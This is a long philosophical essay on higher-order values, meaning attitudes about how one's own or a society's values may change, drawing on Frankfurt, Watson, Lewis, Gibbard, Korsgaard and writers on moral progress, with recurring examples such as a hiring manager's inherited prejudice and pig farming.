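# Higher-order values about how first-order values may change

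## First-order values, higher-order values and value drift

Most of what people call their values are first-order values, which concern how to act or what the world should be like. Examples are opposition to cruelty and the conviction that sick people should get care whether or not they can pay. Higher-order values are values about values, including views about how those values may change. A mother may hope that her children grow up kinder than she is, and a man of thirty may dread turning callous by sixty. Both have a view about which changes in values would be growth and which would be loss, and the members of a society can share such views.

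In *Premise one*, an essay defending the claim that human values are malleable, Ammann (2023) describes a woman called Clara who at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things. Later she comes to think that deceiving people without saying anything false is dishonest too. Both versions are first-order values, since both are about how to behave. We can add to Ammann's story that Clara had always wanted to become more careful about honesty as she got older, and had always been disgusted by the thought of becoming someone who lies whenever it is convenient. This is a higher-order value because it concerns which future versions of herself she would be glad to become, and it doesn't help her decide whether a particular remark is a lie.

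*Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) lists among recent moral shifts in Western societies the higher moral status that people now give to several non-human species. Imagine a society in which nearly everyone condemns cruelty to dogs but finds it acceptable to farm pigs in close confinement. Those are first-order values. Suppose most people there also think that one should follow one's principles even to inconvenient conclusions, and hope that their great-grandchildren will do this better than they do. That hope expresses a higher-order value. If the great-grandchildren then condemn the pig farms, they reject one of their ancestors' first-order values, but they may also be fulfilling their ancestors' hope.

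V0 stands for the values that people hold now, both first-order and higher-order, and V1 for the values that they or their successors hold later. "V0 approves the change to V1" means that someone who judges by V0, before the change, counts it as acceptable or as an improvement. Such a change is called an approved change. "Acceptable" is the weaker condition, since a grandfather may not mind if his grandchildren care less than he does about formal manners, without thinking them any better for it. Approval is a fact about V0 and does not prove that V1 is better. People who hold V0 will also have no view on many possible changes, because nobody has thought of them yet.

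The central question is whether a later generation that changes only in ways V0 approves is in conflict with the present at all. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky discusses the ambition of making ethical decisions that will look good after a great deal of moral progress. He reports that critics commonly ask why they should care how future generations look back on them, since those generations will hold many different views. The critics treat later views as simply different. That may be right about some changes in values, but it is less obvious for changes that people already want. One possible view is that an approved change leaves no conflict. Another is that conflict remains, because people who farm pigs and people who would close the farms still disagree about pigs, even if the change was approved.

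### Changes that leave ultimate values alone

Much of what looks like a change in values is a change in something else, such as a belief. In Ammann's simplest illustration, someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box within reach because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it, but they still like chocolates.

A person's verdict on some matter can be treated as the output of a function, V(b, c), where b stands for factual beliefs, c for circumstances and V for ultimate values, meaning whatever the person values for its own sake. With the yellow box, only b changed. In other cases only c changes. For example, a town forbids watering lawns during a drought and permits it once the reservoirs are full, though its concern for the water supply stays the same. A change of means to a fixed end usually results from a change in b or c. Voters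 who want cheap housing may favour rent control in one decade and new construction in the next because they have changed their minds about what works. Ultimate values have changed only if V has, so that the earlier and later person would reach different verdicts even with the same beliefs and in the same circumstances.

In the pig example, suppose the great-grandchildren condemn the farms because scientists have found that pigs suffer far more than anyone had supposed. If their ancestors would have condemned the farms on the same evidence, V has not changed. If the ancestors already knew how much pigs suffer and did not mind, V has changed. Real cases tend to involve both new evidence and a change in V, and it can be hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

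Ammann considers the objection that every apparent change in values could be of the yellow-box kind. In Ammann's example, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. Perhaps he acquired no new value and only discovered that poetry is an effective way to get pleasure, which he had wanted all along. Ammann's first reply is that one can always postulate a deeper, fixed value behind any change, so the objection explains too much. The second is that this deeper value has so little content that it predicts almost nothing. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure, for example, does not help anyone guess whether he will take to jazz. These replies seem strong against the claim that ultimate values never change, but one still has to examine the particular case to tell whether a generation changed its values or only its beliefs.

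New circumstances make the sorting harder. Ammann's example is contraception. Better methods raised questions about sex, marriage and the social role of women that people had not faced in that form before, and attitudes changed. In terms of the function, the old V gave no clear output for the new c. People had to extend V, and could have done so in more than one way. Ammann argues that this is a real change in values because nobody can already hold a stance on a situation that is new to them.

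Ammann distinguishes three forms of real change. In replacement, a new value replaces an old one on the same issue, as when Anna, who used to eat meat, changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a new value joins the old ones without displacing any, as when Bob, who valued courage, comes to value compassion as well. In refinement, a value the person already had becomes more detailed, as when Clara develops a more demanding idea of honesty. First-order disagreement between V0 and V1 is most visible in replacement. In development and refinement, it may be harder to say what the earlier person would object to.

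When people act against their values at gunpoint, this is not value change, because only their behaviour has changed. And if a change could not have gone any other way, Ammann allows that it may be better to describe it as the unfolding of a fixed value that was there all along. Clara's case is different because she could have refined honesty in other directions, for instance by becoming more tolerant of white lies.

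A whole moral code can change in more ways than one person's idea of honesty. Hopster borrows philosopher John Danaher's list of four things that a moral framework typically specifies: what counts as good and bad, who can act morally and who deserves moral concern, which goods take priority over others, and what pattern of outcomes to aim for, such as the greatest total or enough for everyone. Each can change without the others changing. Hopster thinks history is more open-ended than a fixed list of goods would suggest. For example, sustainability became a clearly articulated value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and chastity has lost much of its moral weight in the West since the 1960s.

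### Value drift as a neutral term

Value drift is change over time in what a person or society ultimately values, whether the change is good or bad. Some writers use the term only for deterioration. *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, a 2019 discussion among effective altruists, opens with a broad definition, which covers any change in values, and a narrow one, which covers only a loss of motivation to do altruistic things. The poster remarks that drift in the narrow sense is almost certainly bad on balance, while the broad sense leaves the question open.

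Formal theory can also encourage the negative reading. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, represents an agent's values by a utility function, and a choice is rational when it maximizes the expected value of that function. On this account, the agent may revise its strategies as it learns, but Ammann notes that any change in the function itself has to look undesirable or irrational.

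A broad, neutral sense of "drift" is more useful here. If the word meant corruption, we would by definition have reason to resist drift, and we couldn't use the word to ask whether some drift is welcome. "Moral progress" has the opposite problem, because it implies that the change is good. A neutral term also suits the variety of ways values change. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in values can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and can come from outside forces, from within, or from no particular cause.

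### Destination, direction and route

Some higher-order values about change concern the values that result, some concern the direction of the change, and others concern how the change happens.

A person who cares about the destination has a view about V1 itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a clear example, which *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes at length. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years, and as a socialist he means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. He would regard any V1 without those ideals as corruption, however he came to lose them.

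The young Russian may not be entitled to bind his older self. On Parfit's theory, a person who changes enough becomes a different self for the purposes of promising, and one self's promises cannot bind another. Beck objects that the young Russian binds a different self when he signs away what his later self will inherit. The objection depends on Parfit's view of persons, but a similar worry arises between generations, where the later people are different people on any theory.

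Someone can also care about the direction in which values change without having particular final values in mind. For example, they may hope that their descendants will be more consistent or extend their sympathy more widely. Whether this hope has come true depends on how V1 compares with V0. People can hold it without knowing what more consistent descendants would conclude about pigs or anything else.

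People can also judge a change in values by its cause, without knowing what the new values are. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, replying under *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, ties belief in progress to the existence of processes of change that the commenter considers reliable and would defer to. In *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, one participant lists ways of changing that people should want to avoid: a blow to the head that alters the personality, years of propaganda that end in love of the "Dear Leader", and the half-conscious adoption of an opinion because it carries high status. The participant suspects that propaganda and status account for many changes that look better founded.

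Trusting a process has a weakness because, as the LessWrong commenter also points out, the same process can produce good changes from one starting point and bad ones from another. If ideas spread according to how nice they sound, that may have helped homosexuality gain acceptance, but it could still spread something harmful next time.

The three kinds of concern can conflict over a single change. Suppose the great-grandchildren come to condemn pig farms after decades of state propaganda. Their ancestors might welcome the direction of the change but be appalled by its route. So "V0 approves the change to V1" must refer to a particular change, including its route, because the same people might approve one route from V0 to V1 and reject another.

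### People who shape their successors

Each generation strongly influences the values of the next, but does not fully choose them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called the existing generation "master both of the training and the entire circumstances" of the one to come. He argued that society has no need to coerce adults for their own good, since it has had their whole childhood to make them capable of rational conduct. He thought the existing generation was too deficient in goodness and wisdom to make the next one perfect, but could make it, as a whole, "as good as, and a little better than" itself, which is already a higher-order value about the direction of change.

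*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on how far schooling can shape attitudes. It studies a textbook reform that the Chinese government introduced province by province between 2004 and 2010. The staggered timing let the researchers separate the effect of the new books from other differences between students. They used official documents to identify the attitudes the government wanted, then surveyed students. They found that the reform had often succeeded in shaping attitudes, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed. According to VoxEU's summary of the research, also titled *Curriculum and ideology*, the new curriculum moved beliefs about democracy in China by about 25% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of only 10%.

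Institutions can influence people's values even after the institutions are gone. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the division of Germany as a natural experiment and found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially in the older cohorts. They expected the gap to close in one to two generations. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that 27 years after reunification East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution and convergence had slowed. The pattern among people born after reunification suggested that parents were passing on their preferences.

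The evidence on law is less consistent. Earlier research in Europe found that legal recognition of same-sex couples was associated with more positive public attitudes. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* uses World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014, including countries outside Europe, and reports an effect only among people who were already generally supportive.

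These studies measure attitudes, and an attitude to democracy or redistribution is partly a belief about how things work, so they do not show how much of the change was in ultimate values. But they are good evidence that a government that writes textbooks or sets up a welfare system has some effect on what its successors will want.

Some philosophers argue that such influence can be a duty. *Shaping people's preferences* (2024) defends tobacco policies that cultivate a taste for healthy living, partly by appealing to how future generations will form their preferences. Zwarthoed examines a less comfortable case, which arises under theories of justice that measure how well off people are by whether they get what they want. These theories permit, and even require, one generation to instil in the next preferences that take few resources to satisfy. The first generation could then use up resources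 it would otherwise have had to save, and its successors, wanting little, would not feel the loss. Zwarthoed thinks these theories can answer the main objections from autonomy and fairness. Someone who still objects to the scheme, even though the successors would be content, has a higher-order value about how one generation may form the values of another.

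## What it is to have a value about one's own values

Tom interviews people for jobs at a hotel. He grew up among adults who called immigrants thieves, and he still feels some distrust when an applicant has a foreign accent. He wishes he did not feel it, and he does not want it to affect whom he hires.

Most of us would side with Tom's wish against his distrust, but it is harder to say why the wish should take priority. Both attitudes are his, and the distrust is older and may be stronger. The same question arises for a society when its hopes for its descendants conflict with its present habits, but philosophers have mostly studied it in individuals.

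### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire.

Some second-order desires have no bearing on how a person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and he may make sure that he can't. In other cases, a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls creatures without them wantons. A wanton may be clever at getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its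 desires it acts on.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to prevail. He struggles against the craving but always takes the drug. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies with the desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict has made the craving his own. He may be morally responsible for taking the drug, even though he would have taken it regardless of which desire he wanted to prevail.

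Tom is like the unwilling addict, except that he can often resist. He wants to judge applicants on their merits, and he wants that desire to guide his choices. The second desire is a second-order volition, and by forming it he sides with fairness and distances himself from his distrust. A contented bigot with the same feelings would identify with them.

Frankfurt does not restrict the grounds for a second-order volition. The volition need not be a moral judgment, and a person may form it carelessly, so a higher-order wish can reflect a prejudice. Commenters on Alicorn's LessWrong post *Wanting to Want* discuss Larry, who is gay and wishes he were not. One argues that Larry has simply become confused about the morality of homosexuality. Larry's wish has the same structure as Tom's, yet most people who side with Tom's would not side with Larry's. Perhaps they favour Tom's wish because they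 think it is a good one, whatever its order. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, raises a similar doubt about addicts. People tend to say that a heroin user's craving is not part of her true self when she wishes it away, but they may say this because they think the craving is bad.

### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's replies

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected to Frankfurt's account on the grounds that second-order volitions are "simply desires". If Tom's distrust conflicts with his desire to be fair, a further desire about those two only adds another contender. Tom might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires does. A third-order desire would not help, because Tom might not care whether it prevails either.

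Higher levels can also disagree with lower ones. *Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong post about extrapolating people's values, quotes an example from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. John smokes and wishes he did not want to, but his attachment to this wish is weaker than his preference for smoking. Stanovich suspects that this third-order judgment might in time erode the wish. He observes that philosophers tend to favour whichever level is highest, but the example gives no obvious reason to do so.

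Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He allowed that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but he thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. On his view, someone who identifies decisively with the desire to concentrate on his work has thereby decided that there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson replied that if a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go any higher, it is still arbitrary. He added that if the commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes second-order desires superfluous or at least secondary.

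In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decisive person to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking for ever but can reasonably stop once confident that further checks would give the same answer. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's higher-order desires, which means having no active interest in changing them. This satisfaction is not another desire, so it needs no further desire to support it.

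I think these replies answer the charge of arbitrariness, because settling a question differs from merely ceasing to ask it. But they depend on confidence or satisfaction, which a person could equally have about a first-order commitment. They also leave open whether the settled attitude is a good one. The adults who taught Tom to distrust immigrants were probably wholehearted about it. Frankfurt mainly wanted to explain what makes a desire a person's own, and his account does that fairly well, but anyone who wants to use higher-order values to distinguish good changes from bad ones needs more than his account provides.

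Watson would say that Tom's authority comes from his judgment about what is worth doing. Watson holds that to value something is to think it good, and that a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. Desires can arise independently of such judgments. For example, upbringing alone may leave someone with an aversion to divorce that persists after they stop seeing any justification for it. Tom's distrust seems to be of this kind. He first judges that he should hire on merit, and his wish not to be moved by his distrust follows from that judgment and gets its authority from it.

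Watson also distinguishes a desire that the person gives no weight from one that other considerations outweigh. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no reason to do it. A man who chooses celibacy may still think he is giving up something good. So a person can approve of a change in their values with or without regret. If Tom's distrust disappeared, he would not think he had lost anything. A colleague who used to favour local applicants out of loyalty to the town might approve of having stopped and still regret the loss.

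On Watson's account, people can criticize and reject some of their values, but only from the standpoint of others that they keep. Someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint from which to do so. If this is right, every higher-order value about change is part of the outlook whose changes it judges.

Neither account deals well with the origin of higher-order attitudes. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their lives, might have effective second-order volitions. He concedes that the same problem affects his own theory. *Disputing Autonomy* classes Frankfurt among "structural" theorists of autonomy and contrasts them with "procedural" theorists such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. Procedural theorists consider how people came to have their attitudes as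 well as how those attitudes fit together.

On Ammann's procedural view, a change in values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. In Ammann's example, Daniel learns to love jazz by listening patiently, while Elsa acquires the same love from a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Ammann counts only Daniel's change as legitimate, without having to decide whether loving jazz is good.

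### Lewis on valuing as desiring to desire

David Lewis used second-order desires to define value itself. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), he says that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that to value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when we are fully acquainted with the thing in imagination, which roughly means having a vivid and accurate idea of what it would be like.

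The theory is meant to explain why values motivate people. Someone who values a thing at least wants to want it, and if their desires are in order, they will also want it and pursue it. On this view, a second-order desire has authority when it would survive full acquaintance with its object. Suppose Tom vividly imagines a hotel that hires no immigrants, including what that is like for those it turns away. If he would then have no desire to want such a hotel, excluding immigrants is not a value for him. This gives Lewis a partial answer to Watson, because acquaintance can give a second-order desire some of the authority that its rank could not. But a committed nationalist might imagine the same hotel just as vividly and still want to want it, because he may have no ignorance for acquaintance to correct.

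Lewis's definition also changes how we should count the levels, because an ordinary first-order value, such as opposition to cruelty, is already a second-order desire. Tom's distrust leads him to want immigrants kept out, but he does not want to want this, so it was never one of his values in Lewis's sense. Losing the distrust would bring his desires into line with the values he already has. A better example of wanting one's values to change would be a man who is proud of his loyalty to his ethnic group, and wants to be loyal, but wishes he were less attached to this ideal. He has a third-order desire, since he desires not to desire to desire something.

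### Gibbard's norms about norms

Allan Gibbard bases his account in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) on norms, which are roughly rules about what to do, think or feel. According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, the book's unifying claim is an analysis of normative judgment, on which calling an action or feeling rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. On this view, someone who calls Tom's distrust irrational, for example, is expressing acceptance of norms that rule it out, not reporting a fact about it.

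Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. He discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many of them accepted that hurting the man was wrong, and would have said so in a discussion, but norms of cooperation and politeness influenced their behaviour more. Tom is in the grip of a norm of wariness towards foreigners, but he does not accept it, because he would not defend it to anyone.

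People accept some higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept. Tom might hold that nobody should accept a rule about a group of people if they learned it from rumour and have never tested it. By this norm, he should not accept the rule he learned as a child, and the norm would apply equally to a rule he liked.

A version of Watson's objection applies here, since a higher-order norm is still only one more norm that somebody accepts. Gibbard can reply that this norm bears on the others because of its content. Similarly, a court's rule against hearsay determines which testimony the court should ignore, so it is not just more testimony. That seems right, but the account does not guarantee that the higher-order norm will prevail in every conflict. If Tom's rule about rumour also required him to give up a conviction he was very sure of, he might reasonably give up the rule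 instead.

### Hume and Korsgaard on surviving scrutiny

David Hume suggested another test in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by which a disposition gains authority if it survives its own scrutiny. Near the end of the book, he observes that our moral sense approves of itself when we reflect on it, because it comes largely from sympathy with other people, and we morally approve of sympathy. Earlier, he argues that human reasoning does less well, because it undermines its own conclusions when it relies only on its own general principles.

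Hume also traces prejudice to general rules that people form too hastily about whole nations, such as that an Irishman cannot be witty and a Frenchman cannot be solid. He thinks we correct such rules with other general rules about how and when our minds tend to go wrong. Tom can correct his distrust of immigrants in the same way. He knows that it began with stories told by people who had hardly met an immigrant, and that children readily believe such stories. Once he understands this, he no longer has any reason to think his distrust is justified.

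Christine Korsgaard calls this method reflective endorsement in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thinks Hume applies it too broadly, because a disposition that is good in general can still lead to the wrong act in a particular case. Following Kant, she asks people to examine each motive before they act on it. A desire gives someone a reason only if they can endorse acting on it. What they can endorse depends on their practical identity, which is the description under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "fair employer". Tom could not act on his distrust and still think of himself as a fair employer.

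People can question their particular identities, so Korsgaard needs a point where the questioning stops. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value the humanity of others. If the argument works, prejudice fails the test even when the bigot is content with it. In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen objects that a gangster devoted to a code of strength and honour might endorse his motives without difficulty. Korsgaard answers that further reflection would lead him to give up the code, but this depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, which many philosophers reject. Without that step, the test gives different results for people who begin with different identities.

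### From Tom to his town

The motives that actually drive a town's council, schools and employers are something like a will in Frankfurt's sense. If most of Tom's neighbours share both his distrust and his wish to be rid of it, but the housing office keeps turning immigrants away, the town is in much the same position as the unwilling addict. But the town needs some way to combine many people's wishes into one, and an unclear or unfair method would weaken the claim that the town as a whole wants to change.

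The comparison is harder to sustain over several generations, because a second-order volition concerns a person's own will and a hope about great-grandchildren concerns what other people will want. Frankfurt also holds that we can want a desire to be our will only if we already have that desire. So the townspeople cannot have a second-order volition for a value that nobody holds yet. They can want their descendants to acquire the value, but that is more like the doctor's wish for a craving he has never felt.

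Lewis's definition refers to "we". Nolan explains that who counts as "we" may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may be talking only about what is valuable for himself. Nolan also reports that Lewis, in letters from 1991, distinguished pursuing a value, which is trying to have it oneself, from promoting it, which is trying to make it widespread. Tom pursues fairness when he checks that his own decisions are fair, and promotes it when he campaigns for fair hiring across the town. Higher-order values about later generations have to involve promoting values rather than pursuing them.

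Lewis denies that his theory quite implies that other things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he admits that "it comes too close for comfort". One way to avoid the implication is to let "we" mean people as they actually are now. Descendants with different dispositions could not then make something valuable, in our sense, just by coming to value it, but they could still discover values that we would have recognized under ideal conditions. If "we" instead refers to each generation in turn, every generation is right about its own values whenever its conditions are ideal, and there is no common standard for comparing them.

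Gibbard's account needs less adjustment, because he thinks that people settle which norms to accept largely by talking to one another. The people of a town can share the higher-order norm that no rule should stand if it survives only because those it harms have no say, without knowing which of their own rules will fail. They can also apply Hume's test together, by asking whether they would still approve of a custom once everyone knew how it began. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard takes up Plato's comparison between a soul and a city, in which each acts as a whole by following its constitution. A town's conclusions may still depend on whom it consults. For example, a custom of excluding immigrants could survive much scrutiny if no immigrants took part.

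### Whose preferences define an ideal?

Several of these accounts appeal to improved conditions of thought, such as calm judgment or full acquaintance. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any such appeal already depends on higher-order attitudes. Their paper is about AI systems that may change what their users want, such as those that recommend songs or videos. They call preferences about one's own preferences "meta-preferences". One of their examples, people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not, is close to Tom's case.

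A common view is that serving someone's interests means respecting their idealized preferences, usually the ones they would have after rational reflection with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues say that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. A person might believe that their true preferences come out in the emotional, fast-moving parts of life, in which case long reflection would give the wrong answer by their own standards. So nobody can say what is in a person's best interests without considering their meta-preferences.

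Tom trusts what he thinks after reflection more than what he feels when an applicant first speaks. His cousin shares his distrust of applicants but believes that a person's first impressions reveal what that person really cares about. Giving both men crime statistics and a month to think respects Tom's view of himself but overrides his cousin's.

The argument shows that a standard procedure is not neutral between people like Tom and his cousin, but it does not quite show that the procedure's requirements are only meta-preferences. Someone could defend the requirement of full information on the ground that decisions based on false beliefs tend to go wrong, whatever the person prefers, and the cousin may be mistaken about what first impressions reveal. But anyone who defends it this way gives up the idea that the procedure gets all its authority from the person it is applied to. Anyone who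 keeps that idea needs to know which meta-preferences count, and this may lead to a regress if each answer depends on another preference.

Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. They also recognize preferences about how preferences form, which can be grounds for condemning manipulation even when people are glad to have the preferences they end up with. On their view, resolving a conflict between a person's attitudes depends on how strong the attitudes are and how they came about, as well as on their rank.

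## Standards in present morality for what counts as progress

Tom's rule against believing rumours about a group identifies what is wrong with his distrust, so it gives him a reason to lose it as well as a wish to. Many people hold similar views about the morality of their whole society, such as that it improves when people become more consistent or stop relying on false beliefs. Such a view is a directional standard, a standard in present morality for which way a change must go to count as progress.

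Most people in the society that condemns cruelty to dogs but confines its pigs may never have compared the two practices. But if they value consistency, their present values support some changes that nobody has proposed yet.

### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar explain in detail how a concern for consistency can change a moral view. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) describes and criticizes their account, in which a person starts with opposite reactions to two cases. She then notices, or somebody points out to her, that the cases are alike in every respect she considers morally relevant. She can look for a difference that would justify her reactions. If she finds none, she must either revise the reaction she is less sure of or give up any claim to have a good reason for either.

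Suppose a woman is appalled that her neighbour keeps a dog in a crate too small for it to turn round in, but she buys pork from a farm that keeps sows the same way. She says crating the dog is wrong because it is an intelligent, sociable animal and the crate makes it miserable. As far as she knows, all of this is also true of a crated sow. If she objects that the farm feeds people, she has to consider whether she would accept crating dogs for food. If she wouldn't, she has reason to condemn the sow crates too. That reason comes from views she already held, and she doesn't need a general theory about animals to reach it.

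In *A Better Ape* (2022), Kumar and Campbell use this account to explain the rapid decline of anti-gay attitudes in the United States. According to May's commentary on the book, *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, they stress that people can conceal their sexual orientation and that there are gay people in every part of the population. Many Americans who condemned gay people as a class already loved a friend, uncle or daughter when they learned that person was gay. They could then reject all gay people, including the person they loved, accept all gay people, or look for a relevant difference between the person they loved and the rest. Kumar and Campbell think that love made it hard to reject that person or to believe in such a difference. Racial prejudice led to fewer of these conflicts because segregation kept black and white Americans out of one another's families and churches.

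### A wider circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that reasoning tends to widen the limited concern for kin and neighbours that humans share with other social animals. Someone who wants his group to accept his conduct has to appeal to considerations that count equally for everyone in it, not just to his own benefit. Once people are used to justifying themselves this way, they can ask why the interests of outsiders should count for less, and "they don't belong to our group" begins to look as arbitrary as "they aren't me". Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on may travel further than he intended. He thinks reasoning leads to equal consideration for every being that has interests, including animals.

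Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls this the dominant view of moral progress but argues for a more pluralist one. Singer's argument relies on consistency, but inclusion is also a standard in its own right. A person may want her descendants to care about more kinds of beings than she does, and count it as progress if they do, even if no argument persuaded them.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell treat inclusion as an especially important kind of progress, though not the only one, and explain in evolutionary terms why it is fragile. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour takes resources to grow. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people grow up among signs that outsiders threaten them with violence, disease or competition for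 resources. People in safer conditions can be more inclusive, but they may become hostile again if the danger returns, or if powerful people persuade them that it has.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but Buchanan and Powell say their case against pessimism requires only that people be flexible in this way. If they are, a generation that grew up in safety may hope its descendants will be more inclusive, but descendants who grow up in fear may not share that hope.

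### False beliefs and prejudice

Almost everyone would prefer their moral views not to depend on mistakes. Correcting a mistake can leave ultimate values unchanged, as when the great-grandchildren condemn pig farms only because they know more about pigs. But false beliefs can also produce attitudes that persist after the beliefs are corrected, as with Tom's distrust. Someone who wants to be free of error will want to lose those attitudes too.

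*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* sorts the corrections that interest Kumar and Campbell into two kinds. Some concern what people are like, such as the discovery that women can excel in high-status work. Others concern how people or animals are treated, such as learning what happens on factory farms. Either kind can change which cases seem alike. A man who thinks women cannot do a judge's work sees no inconsistency in appointing only men, but he will see one if he comes to think they can.

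Injustice can make such errors hard to detect. Buchanan and Powell, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, point out that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims, partly because their power spares them from answering the victims' complaints. A society that denies women an education will contain few educated women, so everyday experience will seem to confirm the belief that women cannot learn. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted, in which an aristocratic Frenchwoman writes fondly to her daughter, then mentions with approval the torture and hanging of tax protesters in the village next to the family's estate.

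If Buchanan and Powell are right, a society may need to remove some injustice before it can see what further progress would require. They would trust a judgment about progress more if people reached it with good factual information, with knowledge of how norms have changed before, and in discussion with the people the norms affect.

### Principles people already profess

People often fail to live by principles they sincerely hold. If a company promises equal pay and then finds that it pays women less for the same work, it can see what it should do by applying the principle it already has.

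In other cases people apply a principle as they understand it, but understand it poorly. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Michele Moody-Adams argues that people do not yet fully grasp some of the moral concepts they use, such as justice. On her view, moral beliefs improve when people understand such a concept more deeply, and practices improve when people build that understanding into their conduct and institutions. Consent is one example. Until 1991, a husband in England could generally not be guilty of raping his wife, because lawyers had reasoned since the seventeenth century that she consented once and for all when she married. Someone who already thought that sex required consent could change their view of marriage by thinking harder about consent and realizing that a vow made years ago is not consent to sex tonight.

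In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), Michael Walzer argues that social critics do best when they interpret the morality their society already lives by. He contrasts the biblical prophets Amos and Jonah. Amos told the Israelites that God despised their festivals while they oppressed the poor, and he could appeal to laws and a history of deliverance from Egypt that they all knew. Jonah went to the foreign city of Nineveh, where he shared no such history with his listeners and could only warn them of destruction. Walzer thinks a society's morality often contains the means to criticize its rulers because rulers have to justify their position to the people they rule. They therefore claim to serve everyone, and their subjects can hold them to that claim.

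This method depends on what the society professes. A critic who interprets the morality of a caste society may find much about the duties of higher castes to lower ones, and much less against the ranking itself. Walzer can reply that few moral traditions are so uniform, and that even a strict hierarchy usually includes some idea, often religious, that the people at the bottom can draw on.

### Progress from problems

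Philip Kitcher, by contrast, defines moral progress without any picture of where morality is heading. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that morality began as a way for small human groups to deal with conflicts that arose when their members cared too little about one another. He thinks people make moral progress when they solve such problems better, just as doctors make progress against diseases without defining perfect health. He calls this progress *from* problems rather than progress *to* a goal. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he gives more attention to people whose complaints go unheard. He wants societies to look for such complaints and judge them by asking what everyone affected would accept if they discussed them together, well informed and trying to understand one another.

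To revise a rule in this way, people ask what problem it was meant to solve, who still suffers under it, and what change would help them without creating a worse problem elsewhere. The answers depend on what problem morality is meant to solve, as the pig farms show. If morality exists to keep the peace among humans, confining pigs isn't a moral problem until some humans object. But it may already be one if morality exists to remedy a lack of concern for others, even though people would have to raise it on the pigs' behalf.

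In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor asks whether the move from one view to another itself removes an error. In his example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he has assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. When he realizes that the two feelings are compatible, he can see that he does love her. He has good reason to trust his new view over his old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. He doesn't need a general test for love that is independent of both views. Taylor thinks that moral arguments can work in the same way, by removing a contradiction or pointing out something a person had overlooked.

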